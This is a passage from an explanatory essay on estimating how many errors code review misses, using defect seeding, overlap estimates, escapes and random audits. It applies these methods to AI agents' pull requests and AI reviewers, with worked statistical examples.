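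Geer also described a related method, removal-capture, in which the first team's finds are fixed before the second team starts. Suppose each team finds a fraction p of the vulnerabilities present when it begins. The first team finds n₁ = p × N, and the second, working with equal effort on what is left, finds n₂ = n₁ × (1 − p). Solving for p gives (n₁ − n₂)/n₁, so the original total is

N = n₁ / p = n₁² / (n₁ − n₂)

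If the first team finds 80 vulnerabilities and the second 60, the estimate is 6,400 / 20 = 320.

Removal-capture is equivalent to the overlap estimate. If the second team had searched the original program, it would also have found about 80 vulnerabilities. Sixty would have been new and 20 would have been on both lists, so the overlap estimate would be 80 × 80 / 20, which is again 320. Removal-capture therefore also underestimates the total when some errors are harder to find than others. In the earlier example of a program with 50 easy and 50 hard errors, the first search finds 50 errors and the second finds 9, so the estimate is 2,500 / 41, or 61 instead of 100.

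The example with 80 and 60 comes from *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, a 2026 article by Aggarwal and Singh that revived Geer's idea. They work for HackerOne, which sells vulnerability-finding services. For comparison, they imagine an AI system that finds 800 vulnerabilities in its first search and 720 in its second, which gives an estimated total of 8,000. They conclude that vulnerabilities were probably always dense and that older methods found too few to show it.

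These numbers are invented, and real ones of the same size would not settle the question, because the formula divides by the difference between two counts, which can vary considerably by chance. With 8,000 vulnerabilities and a 10 percent detection rate, the difference averages 80, with a standard deviation of about 39. A 95 percent range for the difference runs from about 4 to 156, which corresponds to totals from about 4,000 to well over 100,000. In the example with 80 and 60, the range for the total has no upper limit, because the second team could easily have found as many as the first by chance.

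False findings can also inflate the total. If 400 of the AI system's findings in each search were false, and different each time, the true counts would be 400 and 320. The difference would still be 80, but the estimate would fall from 8,000 to 2,000. The two searches must also be equally thorough. If the organization switches to a better model for the second search, that search may find more errors than the first, which would make the estimate negative.

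Aggarwal and Singh's real data come from Firefox. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 searched about 6,000 of the browser's files in two weeks and filed 112 reports. Mozilla, Firefox's developer, confirmed 22 of them as vulnerabilities. That is a striking number for a program with decades of security review, but one search can't show how many vulnerabilities remain.

In a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems searched open-source software for planted vulnerabilities. They found 37 percent of these in the 2024 semifinal and 86 percent in the 2025 final, where they also found 18 real vulnerabilities. Applying the seeding formula to the final gives 18 / 0.86, or about 21 real vulnerabilities, of which the systems missed only 3. That is hard to believe, because one model found 22 in Firefox alone. The planted vulnerabilities were probably much easier for these systems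 to find than the real ones.

### Fictional threats in airport screening

Many airports plant errors in live work using threat image projection, a system that adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that many countries require the system. They explain that airports use it because real threats are so rare, and that it also identifies security officers who miss too many threats.

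Officers don't know in advance which bags contain a fictional threat. When an officer spots one, the system immediately reveals that it was fictional, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a study of how planted targets affect visual search. Officers whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take remedial training.

This gives a detection rate for each officer but doesn't estimate how many real threats got through. The seeding formula multiplies the number of real errors found by S/s, and an airport may find no real bombs in a year. The formula then gives zero missed bombs whether officers detect 95 percent of the fictional ones or 40 percent. It works better for code review because reviewers often find real errors.

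Planting threats also changes how officers search. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people detected a smaller share of targets when 2 percent of images contained one than when 50 percent did. At the lower rate, they looked at fewer objects and decided faster that an image was clear. They also wanted stronger evidence before reporting a threat, so they raised fewer false alarms.

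In a standard model of such decisions, each image gives the viewer an impression of danger, which varies from image to image and is higher on average when there is a threat. The viewer reports every image for which that impression exceeds a threshold. If the averages for threatening and harmless images are two standard deviations apart, a threshold that produces false alarms on 10 percent of harmless images catches 76 percent of the threats. Raising it until false alarms fall to 2 percent lowers the detection rate to 48 percent, although the viewer is just as good at telling threats from harmless images.

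Adding fictional threats makes threats less rare in the images officers see. If one bag in 100,000 contains a real threat and an airport adds a fictional one to every fiftieth bag, officers see a threat in about 2 percent of images instead of 0.001 percent. Four experiments in the probe-trials study tested whether planted targets help people find rare ones, including rare targets that look different from the planted ones, and whether the immediate feedback matters. If planted targets do help, adding fictional threats improves officers' detection as well as measuring it.

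This gives an organization that wants an estimate a reason to plant errors continuously. Reviewers may be more alert to both planted and real errors while planting continues, so the estimate for that period can still be right. But applying the detection rate from that period to other periods can give a wrong estimate. Suppose reviewers find 76 percent of errors during a one-month test but only 48 percent in an ordinary month, when they find 120 real errors. The test rate implies that they missed 38 errors that month, but they actually missed 130.

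An AI reviewer that starts each review afresh has no memory of how rare errors have been, so planting errors should affect it less. The people who read its findings and decide which to act on may still become less attentive when real errors are rare.

Airports have also had trouble disguising the fictional threats and keeping complete records. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that some of these threats look unrealistic because of visual artifacts or implausible situations. Officers may learn to spot the artifacts instead of the weapons, and immediate feedback gives them many examples to learn from. In *Aviation Security* (2016), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined six years of results from American airports. Some airports had failed to submit complete results in every one of those years. GAO found that this limited how much the Transportation Security Administration, which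 runs the checkpoints, could use the results to improve training. The administration issued new procedures in October 2016.

### Planting errors in other people's software

Unlike a fictional gun, which disappears from the screen once the officer has dealt with it, an error planted in a program stays there until somebody removes it, and it can do real damage if it reaches users.

The best-known case involved Linux, the operating system that runs most internet servers. In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota used false names to send Linux's maintainers a handful of proposed changes that appeared to fix small problems. Most would have introduced a vulnerability. Wu and Lu wanted to show that an attacker could get such changes, which they called "hypocrite commits," past review. They planned to warn the maintainers before anyone merged the code, but they had not asked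 for permission.

The maintainers reacted angrily when they learned the details in April 2021. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior, stopped accepting contributions from the university. Volunteers then re-reviewed more than 400 earlier changes from its staff and students because nobody could be sure which to trust. Nearly all of those changes had been made in good faith. The researchers apologized and withdrew their paper.

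The experiment was too small to produce a useful detection rate. Even if reviewers catch four out of four planted errors, the 95 percent interval for their detection rate runs from 51 to 100 percent. The maintainers spent far more time dealing with the aftermath than Wu and Lu had spent on the experiment.

Reviewers can consent to having errors planted in the work they review over the coming months without knowing where or when. Knowing about the errors may make them more careful for a while, which is another reason to continue the seeding for a long time and give little weight to the first weeks. Reviewers should also know whether the results will affect their evaluations, since people who fear a bad score may report every suspicion.

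Someone outside the review has to keep a record of the planted errors, and an automatic check should block the merge until that person has removed the errors. An AI agent that revises its pull request between two reviews may rewrite lines containing a planted error, so the person keeping the record should also note which version each reviewer saw.

### Errors that human reviewers missed

An organization can test an AI reviewer without planting errors by using escapes, which are errors discovered after people reviewed and merged the changes that contained them. It can check whether the AI reviewer would have caught them.

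*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRBugBench, a benchmark of 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each with one known error. In half of them, a human reviewer pointed out the error and the pull request's author corrected it before the merge. In the other half, the error was merged, and somebody reported and fixed it later.

The AI reviewers received each project as it stood at the time, without internet access or later history, and nobody told them that the change contained an error. They ranked their findings by severity, and an error counted as found if a panel of three AI models judged that it was among the first five. The table shows six of the ten models tested.

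| Model | Errors people found before merging | Errors people found after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.3% | 47.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% |

All ten models did 15 to 23 percentage points worse on the errors found later, which human reviewers had missed. Claude Opus 5 missed 36 percent of these errors, compared with 20 percent of the errors the reviewers had caught.

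Such a gap arises whenever errors that are hard for people are also hard for AI. In the program with 50 easy and 50 hard errors, each reviewer finds half of all the errors. But each finds 82 percent of the errors the other found and only 18 percent of the errors the other missed. So an organization that tests an AI reviewer only on errors from past review comments will overestimate how many of the remaining errors the AI would catch.

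The results for Claude Opus 5 also provide a rare test of an overlap estimate between a human reviewer and an AI model.

| | Opus 5 found it | Opus 5 missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers found it | 398 | 102 |
| Human reviewers missed it | 321 | 179 |

The overlap method would estimate the number in the last cell as 102 × 321 / 398, or about 82. The actual number is 179, more than twice as many. For the ten models, the estimate would be between 37 and 53 percent of the true number.

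Yang and colleagues chose to include 500 errors of each kind, so the benchmark can't measure what share of errors human reviewers catch. That choice doesn't affect the proportional shortfall in the estimate, because with 1,000 escapes and the same detection rates, both the estimate and the true number would double.

Mistakes in the benchmark may explain part of the gap. To find the change that introduced each error, Yang and colleagues identified the last change to the lines that the correction replaced. That change may only have tidied the code around an older error. An AI model checked 1,168 of these matches and rejected 432 (37 percent). In a final sample of 40 errors of both kinds, the researchers judged 37 to be real and detectable from the information available. If the three exceptions were all escapes, about 15 percent of the escapes would be invalid, and Opus 5 would have found roughly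 76 percent of the valid ones. That would remove most of the gap, but with only three exceptions, this is a worst case rather than a likely one.

A detection rate from public projects may not apply inside a company. When Yang and colleagues added 800 pull requests from two very large private projects at one company, the models' detection rates fell by up to 25.5 percentage points. Only 23 percent of the errors in the private projects were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46 percent in the public projects, but this difference explained just a fifth of the drop. The researchers suggest that the private projects also require specialized knowledge that the models did not acquire in training, and they recommend that developers build a similar test from their own records.

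The rate also depends on how many findings people read. Opus 5 identified 36 percent of the escapes with its first finding and 69 percent with its first ten. Yang and colleagues did not measure how many of the other findings were false, so the benchmark does not show how much work the longer list would create.

Linux developers have tried a similar test on Sashiko, an AI system that reviews proposed changes to Linux. They ran it on changes that developers had merged and later had to correct, and it caught about 50 percent of the errors, according to *False positive identification rate* (Paf, 2026), a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN. The comment is a secondhand report from an enthusiastic user and gives no sample size, so the figure is only a rough guide.

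All the errors in that test had escaped human review, so the 50 percent figure measures what Sashiko could add to the existing process. If the figure is right, running Sashiko on every change would have prevented about half of the known escapes, as long as developers acted on its comments. Its detection rate for all errors would probably be higher, because the test lacks easy errors. Another reader objected that developers might introduce new errors while responding to mistaken comments. Paf had rarely seen Sashiko be wrong when it firmly labeled something an error, but its more tentative comments were less reliable.

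### Escapes that nobody has found yet

Organizations can also use escapes, the errors that review missed, to calculate a detection rate for their own review, as IBM did with the Aetna program in the 1970s. They divide the number of errors found in review by the number of all errors known so far. The result is too high at first and falls as more escapes are found.

Suppose a month's work contains 100 errors, of which reviewers find 60. Of the 40 they miss, 10 never cause a problem that anyone notices. Each of the other 30 has a 10 percent chance of being discovered in a given month.

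| Months since the merge | Known escapes | Apparent detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 88% |
| 6 | 14 | 81% |
| 12 | 22 | 74% |
| 24 | 28 | 68% |
| No limit | 30 | 67% |

The true rate is 60 percent, but people can't discover it by waiting longer because nobody ever notices 10 of the errors. Some of these may be harmless, but others, such as a calculation that is slightly wrong for years, may do damage that people attribute to something else.

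The delay is especially misleading when an organization has just changed how it works. If it started using AI agents three months ago, the agents' pull requests will appear to have fewer escapes than its programmers' year-old work, even if both contain the same number of errors. A fair comparison counts only the escapes discovered within the same time after each merge, such as 90 days. The organization could also project later discoveries from the dates of earlier ones, but PROBE's data on fixes supported such forecasts only for the next few years.

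Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people. The agents' changes were about as likely as the human ones, or somewhat less likely, to introduce an error that later needed fixing, and most differences were not statistically significant. This is reassuring about agents relative to people, but it is weaker evidence of how many errors either group left behind. Most of the agents' pull requests in the full collection came from OpenAI's Codex, released in May 2025, and the researchers finished collecting data that November, so an error in one of those changes had at most about six months to be found. The projects may also find errors in the two kinds of code at different speeds, for example if agents work more often on parts of a program that few people use.

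### Code that nobody reviewed

Much agent-written code never gets a review that defect seeding or capture-recapture could evaluate. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in reasonably popular GitHub projects. For some of the projects, they could also compare agents' pull requests with human ones.

| | Agents, all projects | Agents, projects with both | People, projects with both |
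|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| Reviewed only by people | 4% | 6% | 17% |
| Reviewed by both | 12% | 24% | 14% |

Across all the projects, 84 percent of the agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. This high figure mostly reflects which projects are in the larger group. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, the share without a human reviewer was 70 percent for agents and 69 percent for people, which suggests that people don't neglect agents' work in particular. The clearer difference is that review by people alone, without AI, was much more common for human work.

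Not even all the pull requests with a human reviewer were read carefully. About 28 percent of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI system, such as a request to fix a failed check. Duma and colleagues classified another 65 percent as human review, but that category includes remarks like "thanks" and "lgtm", short for "looks good to me". But the person who gave an agent its task may have read the result closely and merged it without commenting.

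For the 61 percent of changes with no recorded review, neither method can give an estimate. There are no lists to compare and no reviewer to find planted errors, so the seeding formula would divide zero by zero. Where only AI reviewed the change, an organization could plant errors to measure one model or compare two, but the two models' lists would probably overlap too much because models tend to miss the same errors. The 12 percent reviewed by both a person and an AI offer a better comparison, provided the person did not read the AI's comments first.

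An organization cannot assume that results from reviewed pull requests hold for unreviewed ones, because people choose which changes to review. They may pick large or risky changes, which contain more errors, or short ones, which are quicker to read. To learn about the unreviewed changes, the organization would have to review a random sample of them. Until then, its only evidence is the errors that tests and users happen to reveal, and code that nobody tests or uses will show no errors, however many it contains.

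## A worked estimate for agent-written code

The company in this example is invented. Its AI agents write 400 pull requests in a month, and its usual review finds 180 errors in them, not counting false findings. The company uses both methods to estimate how many errors the review missed.

The team seeds 60 errors across the month's pull requests, and the review finds 45 of them, or 75 percent. If it caught real errors at the same rate, the 180 it found imply a total of 180 / 0.75 = 240, so it missed 60. The 95 percent interval for the detection rate is 63 to 84 percent, which corresponds to between 34 and 107 missed errors.

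For an overlap estimate, the company picks 100 of the 400 pull requests at random and has a second reviewer search them without seeing the earlier comments. The usual review had found 45 real errors in these 100. The second reviewer finds 40, and 30 errors are on both lists. The estimated total is 45 × 40 / 30 = 60, so the usual review missed an estimated 15 errors in the sample. Multiplying by four gives 60 missed errors for the month, the same as the seeding estimate. The interval is slightly wider, from 30 to 121, because the usual review's detection rate is now estimated from only the 40 errors the second reviewer found.

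### Why agreement is weak evidence

The example uses numbers chosen to make the two estimates match exactly. With samples this small, the estimates would typically differ by more than 20 errors even if both methods worked perfectly. Even a close match would be weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because a single cause can make both too low by the same amount.

Suppose the 400 pull requests contain 240 errors like the planted ones and another 120 that neither reviewer can recognize, perhaps because they break a business rule that nobody wrote down. The usual review finds 180 of the 240 recognizable errors and 45 of the 60 planted ones, or 75 percent of each. The random sample contains 60 recognizable errors, and the two reviewers find 45 and 40 of them, with 30 in common. All the counts are the same as before, so both methods still estimate 60 missed errors, but the review missed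 180.

The table shows three situations that would produce exactly these counts.

| Unrecognizable errors | Share of real errors missed (planted: 25%) | Correlation between the two reviews | Both estimates | Actually missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 120 | 50% | 0.45 | 60 | 180 |
| 480 | 75% | 0.62 | 60 | 540 |

If the review misses real errors twice as often as planted ones, it missed 180, and if it misses them three times as often, it missed 540. The correlations that would hide this from the overlap estimate are realistic, because AI judges strongly share errors, as do repeated reviews by one model. Mahmud also had three commercial models judge each hardware module five times, and all five verdicts were identical for 93 to 94 percent of the modules. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues for replacing human reviewers with agents, warns that a model family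 may overlook in review the same kinds of vulnerability it tends to write.

It is hard to say which row of the table is most realistic. The AI reviewers in Mahmud's experiment missed 5.6 percent of real errors and 1.8 percent of mutants, a roughly threefold difference. The company's review misses 25 percent of planted errors, or one for every three it finds. Tripling that percentage gives 75 percent, or three missed for every one found, which means 540 missed errors. Tripling the ratio of missed to found errors instead gives one missed for every one found, which means 180. Mahmud's results fit both calculations equally well, because the two hardly differ when reviewers miss so few errors.

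The gap can also be much larger. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, tested five AI reviewers on planted errors and on real ones from open-source projects. The best model's F1 score, which combines detection rate and precision, was 0.85 on planted errors and 0.07 on real ones. Much of this difference probably comes from the size of the code changes, which had a median of 5 lines for planted errors and 117 for real ones. The researchers also generated the list of real errors automatically from the lines each correction changed, which can include formatting and unrelated edits. The company should at least plant its errors in pull requests of ordinary size.

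### How many errors to plant

If the company planted 240 errors instead of 60 and the review found 180 of them, the range would be 45 to 80 missed errors instead of 34 to 107.

Comparing two detection rates takes more planted errors than many people would expect. Suppose the company wants to know whether a new procedure raises the rate from 80 to 90 percent. The usual standard is 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of getting a statistically significant result if the improvement is real. The number of planted errors needed in each group is

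n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. With rates of 0.8 and 0.9, n is about 199, so the company would have to plant nearly 400 errors in total. The table in MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test* gives almost the same number, 201. It gives 295 for telling 70 percent from 80, but only 64 for telling 70 percent from 90.

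With 60 planted errors a month, the company would probably notice a large change, but it would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an improvement from 80 to 90 percent. Comparing two reviewers usually takes fewer planted errors if both search the same pull requests, because neither can do better just by getting an easier set.

If the review found all 60 planted errors, the seeding formula would estimate zero missed errors, but a reviewer who misses 5 percent of such errors has about a 5 percent chance of finding all 60. The result supports a detection rate of at least 95 percent, which allows for about 9 missed errors alongside the 180 found. To support a rate of at least 99 percent, the review would have to find about 300 planted errors without missing any. Either result would apply only to errors like the planted ones.

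The overlap estimate also needs more data if nobody works out which errors both reviewers found. Gadrich and Katriel's method uses only the number of errors each reviewer found in each item, and they give a formula for its precision. By that formula, the company's 100 doubly reviewed pull requests would give an estimated detection rate with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, compared with 7 when somebody matches the errors. Their method would need about 460 pull requests to reach 7 points, more than the agents write in a month.

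### Auditing a random sample

The most useful addition to either method is a much deeper audit of a few pull requests, chosen at random after the usual review is finished. The auditors should work differently from the reviewers, since otherwise they may miss the same errors. For example, they could run the program, write new tests, prove properties of the code, or consult experts on the business.

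Suppose the company audits 40 of the 400 pull requests. The usual review found 18 real errors in these, and the audit finds 12 more. That implies 120 missed errors in the month, twice the seeding estimate. If missed errors occur independently, the 95 percent range is about 62 to 210.

The company can use this result to correct later estimates made without an audit. If next month's review finds 48 of 60 planted errors and 200 real ones, seeding implies 50 missed errors, and doubling this gives 100. The correction is uncertain, since the audit's range corresponds to factors from about 1 to 3.5, but the company cannot simply replace it with one measured elsewhere. Kläs, Nakao and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment*, point out that review effectiveness varies too much between settings for published figures to be used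 directly. They cite a literature survey that found more than 100 factors affecting either review effectiveness or the number of errors in the work.

An audit can also calibrate an AI judge that checks every pull request. Suppose 10 of the 40 audited pull requests contained missed errors and the judge had flagged 6 of them, along with 3 of the 30 that were sound. It therefore flags 60 percent of faulty pull requests (its sensitivity) and clears 90 percent of sound ones (its specificity). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a standard correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

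share faulty = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge flags 100 of next month's 400 pull requests, the estimated share that are faulty is (0.25 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.9 − 1) = 30 percent, or 120 pull requests. But the 60 percent sensitivity comes from only 10 cases. If the true sensitivity were 80 percent, the estimate would be 86 faulty pull requests, and if it were 40 percent, the estimate would be 200.

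### Small audits and uneven risks

*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) studies the same problem in searches for legal documents, where lawyers estimate what a search missed by checking a random sample of the documents it rejected. In one example, a search finds 1,000 relevant documents but misses 3,000 others, which are among the 100,000 it rejected. A sample of 100 rejected documents has about a 5 percent chance of containing no relevant ones, which would make the search look perfect. Webber warns that people who evaluate their own searches have a perverse incentive to take smaller samples, since these are less likely to include anything they missed.

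The company could make the same mistake by auditing only 10 pull requests. If the audit found no missed errors, the month's total could still plausibly be as high as 120.

An audit's precision depends mainly on how many missed errors it finds, so the number of items checked can be misleading. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes vendors of legal search software for implying that a sample of 385 documents measures a search's detection rate to within 5 percentage points. The margin of error can be several times larger.

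Webber also explains how dividing the work into groups can make the estimate more accurate. Suppose 100 of the company's pull requests are large and 300 are small. The company audits 20 of each and finds 10 missed errors in the large ones and 2 in the small ones. Each audited large pull request represents 5, and each audited small one represents 15, so the estimate is 10 × 5 + 2 × 15 = 80. Multiplying all 12 errors by 10 would give 120, which is too high because the audit included a larger share of the large pull requests.

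### What a deep audit costs and misses

Expert audits are expensive, and their results depend on the method. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks for testing AI models. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, while a separate review by software engineers found 249. Five engineers examined each flagged task, which required 1,430 reviews. Neither total includes faulty tasks that the filter missed, because both groups looked only at flagged tasks. Reviewing a random sample of the other 445 would have allowed an estimate of how many it missed.

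Experts can also disagree about whether something is an error. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests by AI agents. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates that the maintainers would reject about half of the agents' work that had passed automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes, without being told that their projects had already merged them, and accepted only 68 percent. Some rejections concerned code quality rather than errors. If the company counted every expert objection as a missed error, its total would be too high, so it should ask auditors to demonstrate each failure.

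Running the program is one way to do that. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes tests for risky code changes at Facebook's parent company. One version of the system asks an AI model what a change is meant to do and how it could go wrong. It plants these possible errors in the old program, writes tests that detect them, and runs the tests on the new program. A test that passes on the old program but fails on the new one may have found an error. Over about six weeks, the researchers took 41 such failures to engineers. Eight were real errors, and four of those would have caused serious problems. Engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm.

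Every test has to pass on the old program, so the system cannot check new features. Becker and colleagues also chose the riskiest changes, which is sensible for preventing failures, but it means their results can't be used to estimate the number of errors in all of Meta's code.

Mathematical proof can rule out some kinds of error for every possible input. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software and prove properties of it. Three parts of the project together took about 16 hours of human supervision and cost about 150 euros in AI usage. The proofs succeeded, but in one part the agent had swapped two fields when calculating an encryption key. No proof covered their order, and the error became apparent only when the program failed to communicate with existing software. In another part, the agent correctly proved properties of a program whose specification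 was wrong for some settings, and standard test data exposed the mistake.

The tools that check proofs can be faulty too. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) reports defects in three proof checkers and five solvers (programs that search for solutions or show that none exist). Several solvers wrongly reported that a problem had no solution, which in a security analysis might mean "no attack is possible". Philipp's system uses two checkers written by separate AI agents, but the checkers are not fully independent, because the agents writing one could read the theories behind the other.

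The company's audit probably missed some errors too, so its estimate of 120 is a minimum unless chance or false findings inflated it. But it includes errors that both the usual review and the second reviewer missed, which neither of the original estimates could reveal.

### When the company needs the total

Some decisions depend on how many errors remain. Suppose another review of the month's work would cost $20,000 and find half of the missed errors, and each missed error would otherwise cost $400 later. The review pays for itself if there are more than 100 missed errors. With 60, it avoids only $12,000 in later costs, but with 180, it avoids $36,000. The company therefore only needs to know whether the total is above 100. Neither estimate can settle this, because both ranges include 100. Chance alone gives the seeding estimate a range of 34 to 107, and the audit's range is 62 to 210.

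Other decisions need only a comparison, such as which of two reviewers to use or whether a new checklist helps. Suppose the review finds 51 of 60 planted errors next month instead of 45. The estimated number of missed errors per real error found then falls by 47 percent. This percentage is correct even if the estimates of missed errors are too low by a factor of three, as long as the factor is the same in both months. The difference must also be larger than chance would be likely to produce. With 60 planted errors each month, a difference at least this large would appear about one time in six even if the review had not changed.

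### When comparisons break

A new agent can make a comparison misleading even if the review stays the same. In the earlier situation, the code had 240 recognizable errors and 120 unrecognizable ones. A better agent might halve the recognizable errors to 120 but still make 120 unrecognizable ones. The review would then find 90 real errors and still detect 75 percent of the planted ones, so the estimate of missed errors would fall from 60 to 30. The company would conclude that it had halved the number of missed errors, but the true number would have fallen only from 180 to 150.

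Changes to an AI reviewer can have similar effects because they may help it find planted errors more than real ones, or the reverse. Even the format of its answer matters. When Mahmud told GPT-4.1 to trace the logic and explain its reasoning before giving a verdict, its accuracy rose from 70 to 86 percent, mostly because it rejected fewer correct modules. Comparing the number of findings is also unreliable because the share that are valid varies between models. Paina and colleagues found that this share was 64 to 73 percent for three models and 89 to 95 percent for the others they checked.

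An AI judge's calibration has the same weakness. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the Rogan-Gladen correction can be reused for a different model's work only if the judge's error rates are the same for that work. If the new agent makes errors that are harder to recognize, the judge's sensitivity falls and the old correction underestimates the total.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, recommend repeating the validation after any change to the model, data or procedure. They also show why fewer remaining errors need not mean a better reviewer. Suppose an AI model selects the riskiest 20 percent of pull requests for human review, and these include 60 percent of the faulty ones. By their formula, the share of faulty pull requests among those nobody reviewed is

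share faulty overall × (1 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.2)

If 30 percent of all pull requests are faulty, this figure is 15 percent. If a better agent lowers that share to 10 percent, the figure falls to 5 percent, even though the selection is no better.

Comparisons based on later corrections should control for how active the programmers were. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that programmers at one company were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit an error correction within a week of a pull request written with AI than after other pull requests. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, which suggests they were simply busier. Comparisons of problem counts should also control for the size of the changes. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) used an automated analyzer on 1,210 merged pull requests by five AI agents. The agents differed in how many problems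 they introduced, but most of the difference disappeared after accounting for how much code they had changed.

When the company replaces its agent or reviewer, it should therefore repeat the deep audit. It can also run the old and new reviewers on the same pull requests for a while, so that it doesn't mistake a change in the agents' work for a change in the review.

### Weighting errors by severity

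So far, the example has treated all errors as equally important. Kumar and colleagues show that weighting errors by severity can affect the choice of reviewer. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a higher F1 score than Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.365 compared with 0.343. But when they gave critical errors a weight of 4, high-severity errors 2, medium 1 and low 0.5, Sonnet scored higher, 0.543 compared with 0.485. These weights make one critical error as important as eight low-severity ones, which may be far too few if a critical error could expose customers' records.

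It is safer to estimate the errors at each level of severity separately before choosing any weights. Suppose 20 of the company's 60 planted errors were serious and 40 were minor, and the review found 12 of the serious ones and 33 of the minor ones. It also found 180 real errors, of which 30 were serious and 150 were minor.

| | Detection rate for planted errors | Real errors found | Estimated missed |
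|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| Minor | 82.5% | 150 | 32 |

The total drops from 60 to 52 because serious errors were a third of the planted errors but only a sixth of the real ones found. Serious errors make up 38 percent of the estimated missed errors, or 71 percent if each counts four times as much as a minor one.

The estimate for serious errors is also the least certain, with a range of about 8 to 48. The company could narrow the range by making 40 of its 60 planted errors serious. If the review again found 60 percent of them, the range would be 11 to 37.

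A purely random audit is inefficient for finding serious errors. If the review missed 20 of them in 400 pull requests, an audit of 40 would include only two on average and would have about a 13 percent chance of including none. The company should therefore audit a larger share of its riskiest pull requests, such as those that handle payments or passwords, and weight each group appropriately when calculating the total. It still has to audit some of the others, since a change that looks harmless can also contain a serious error.
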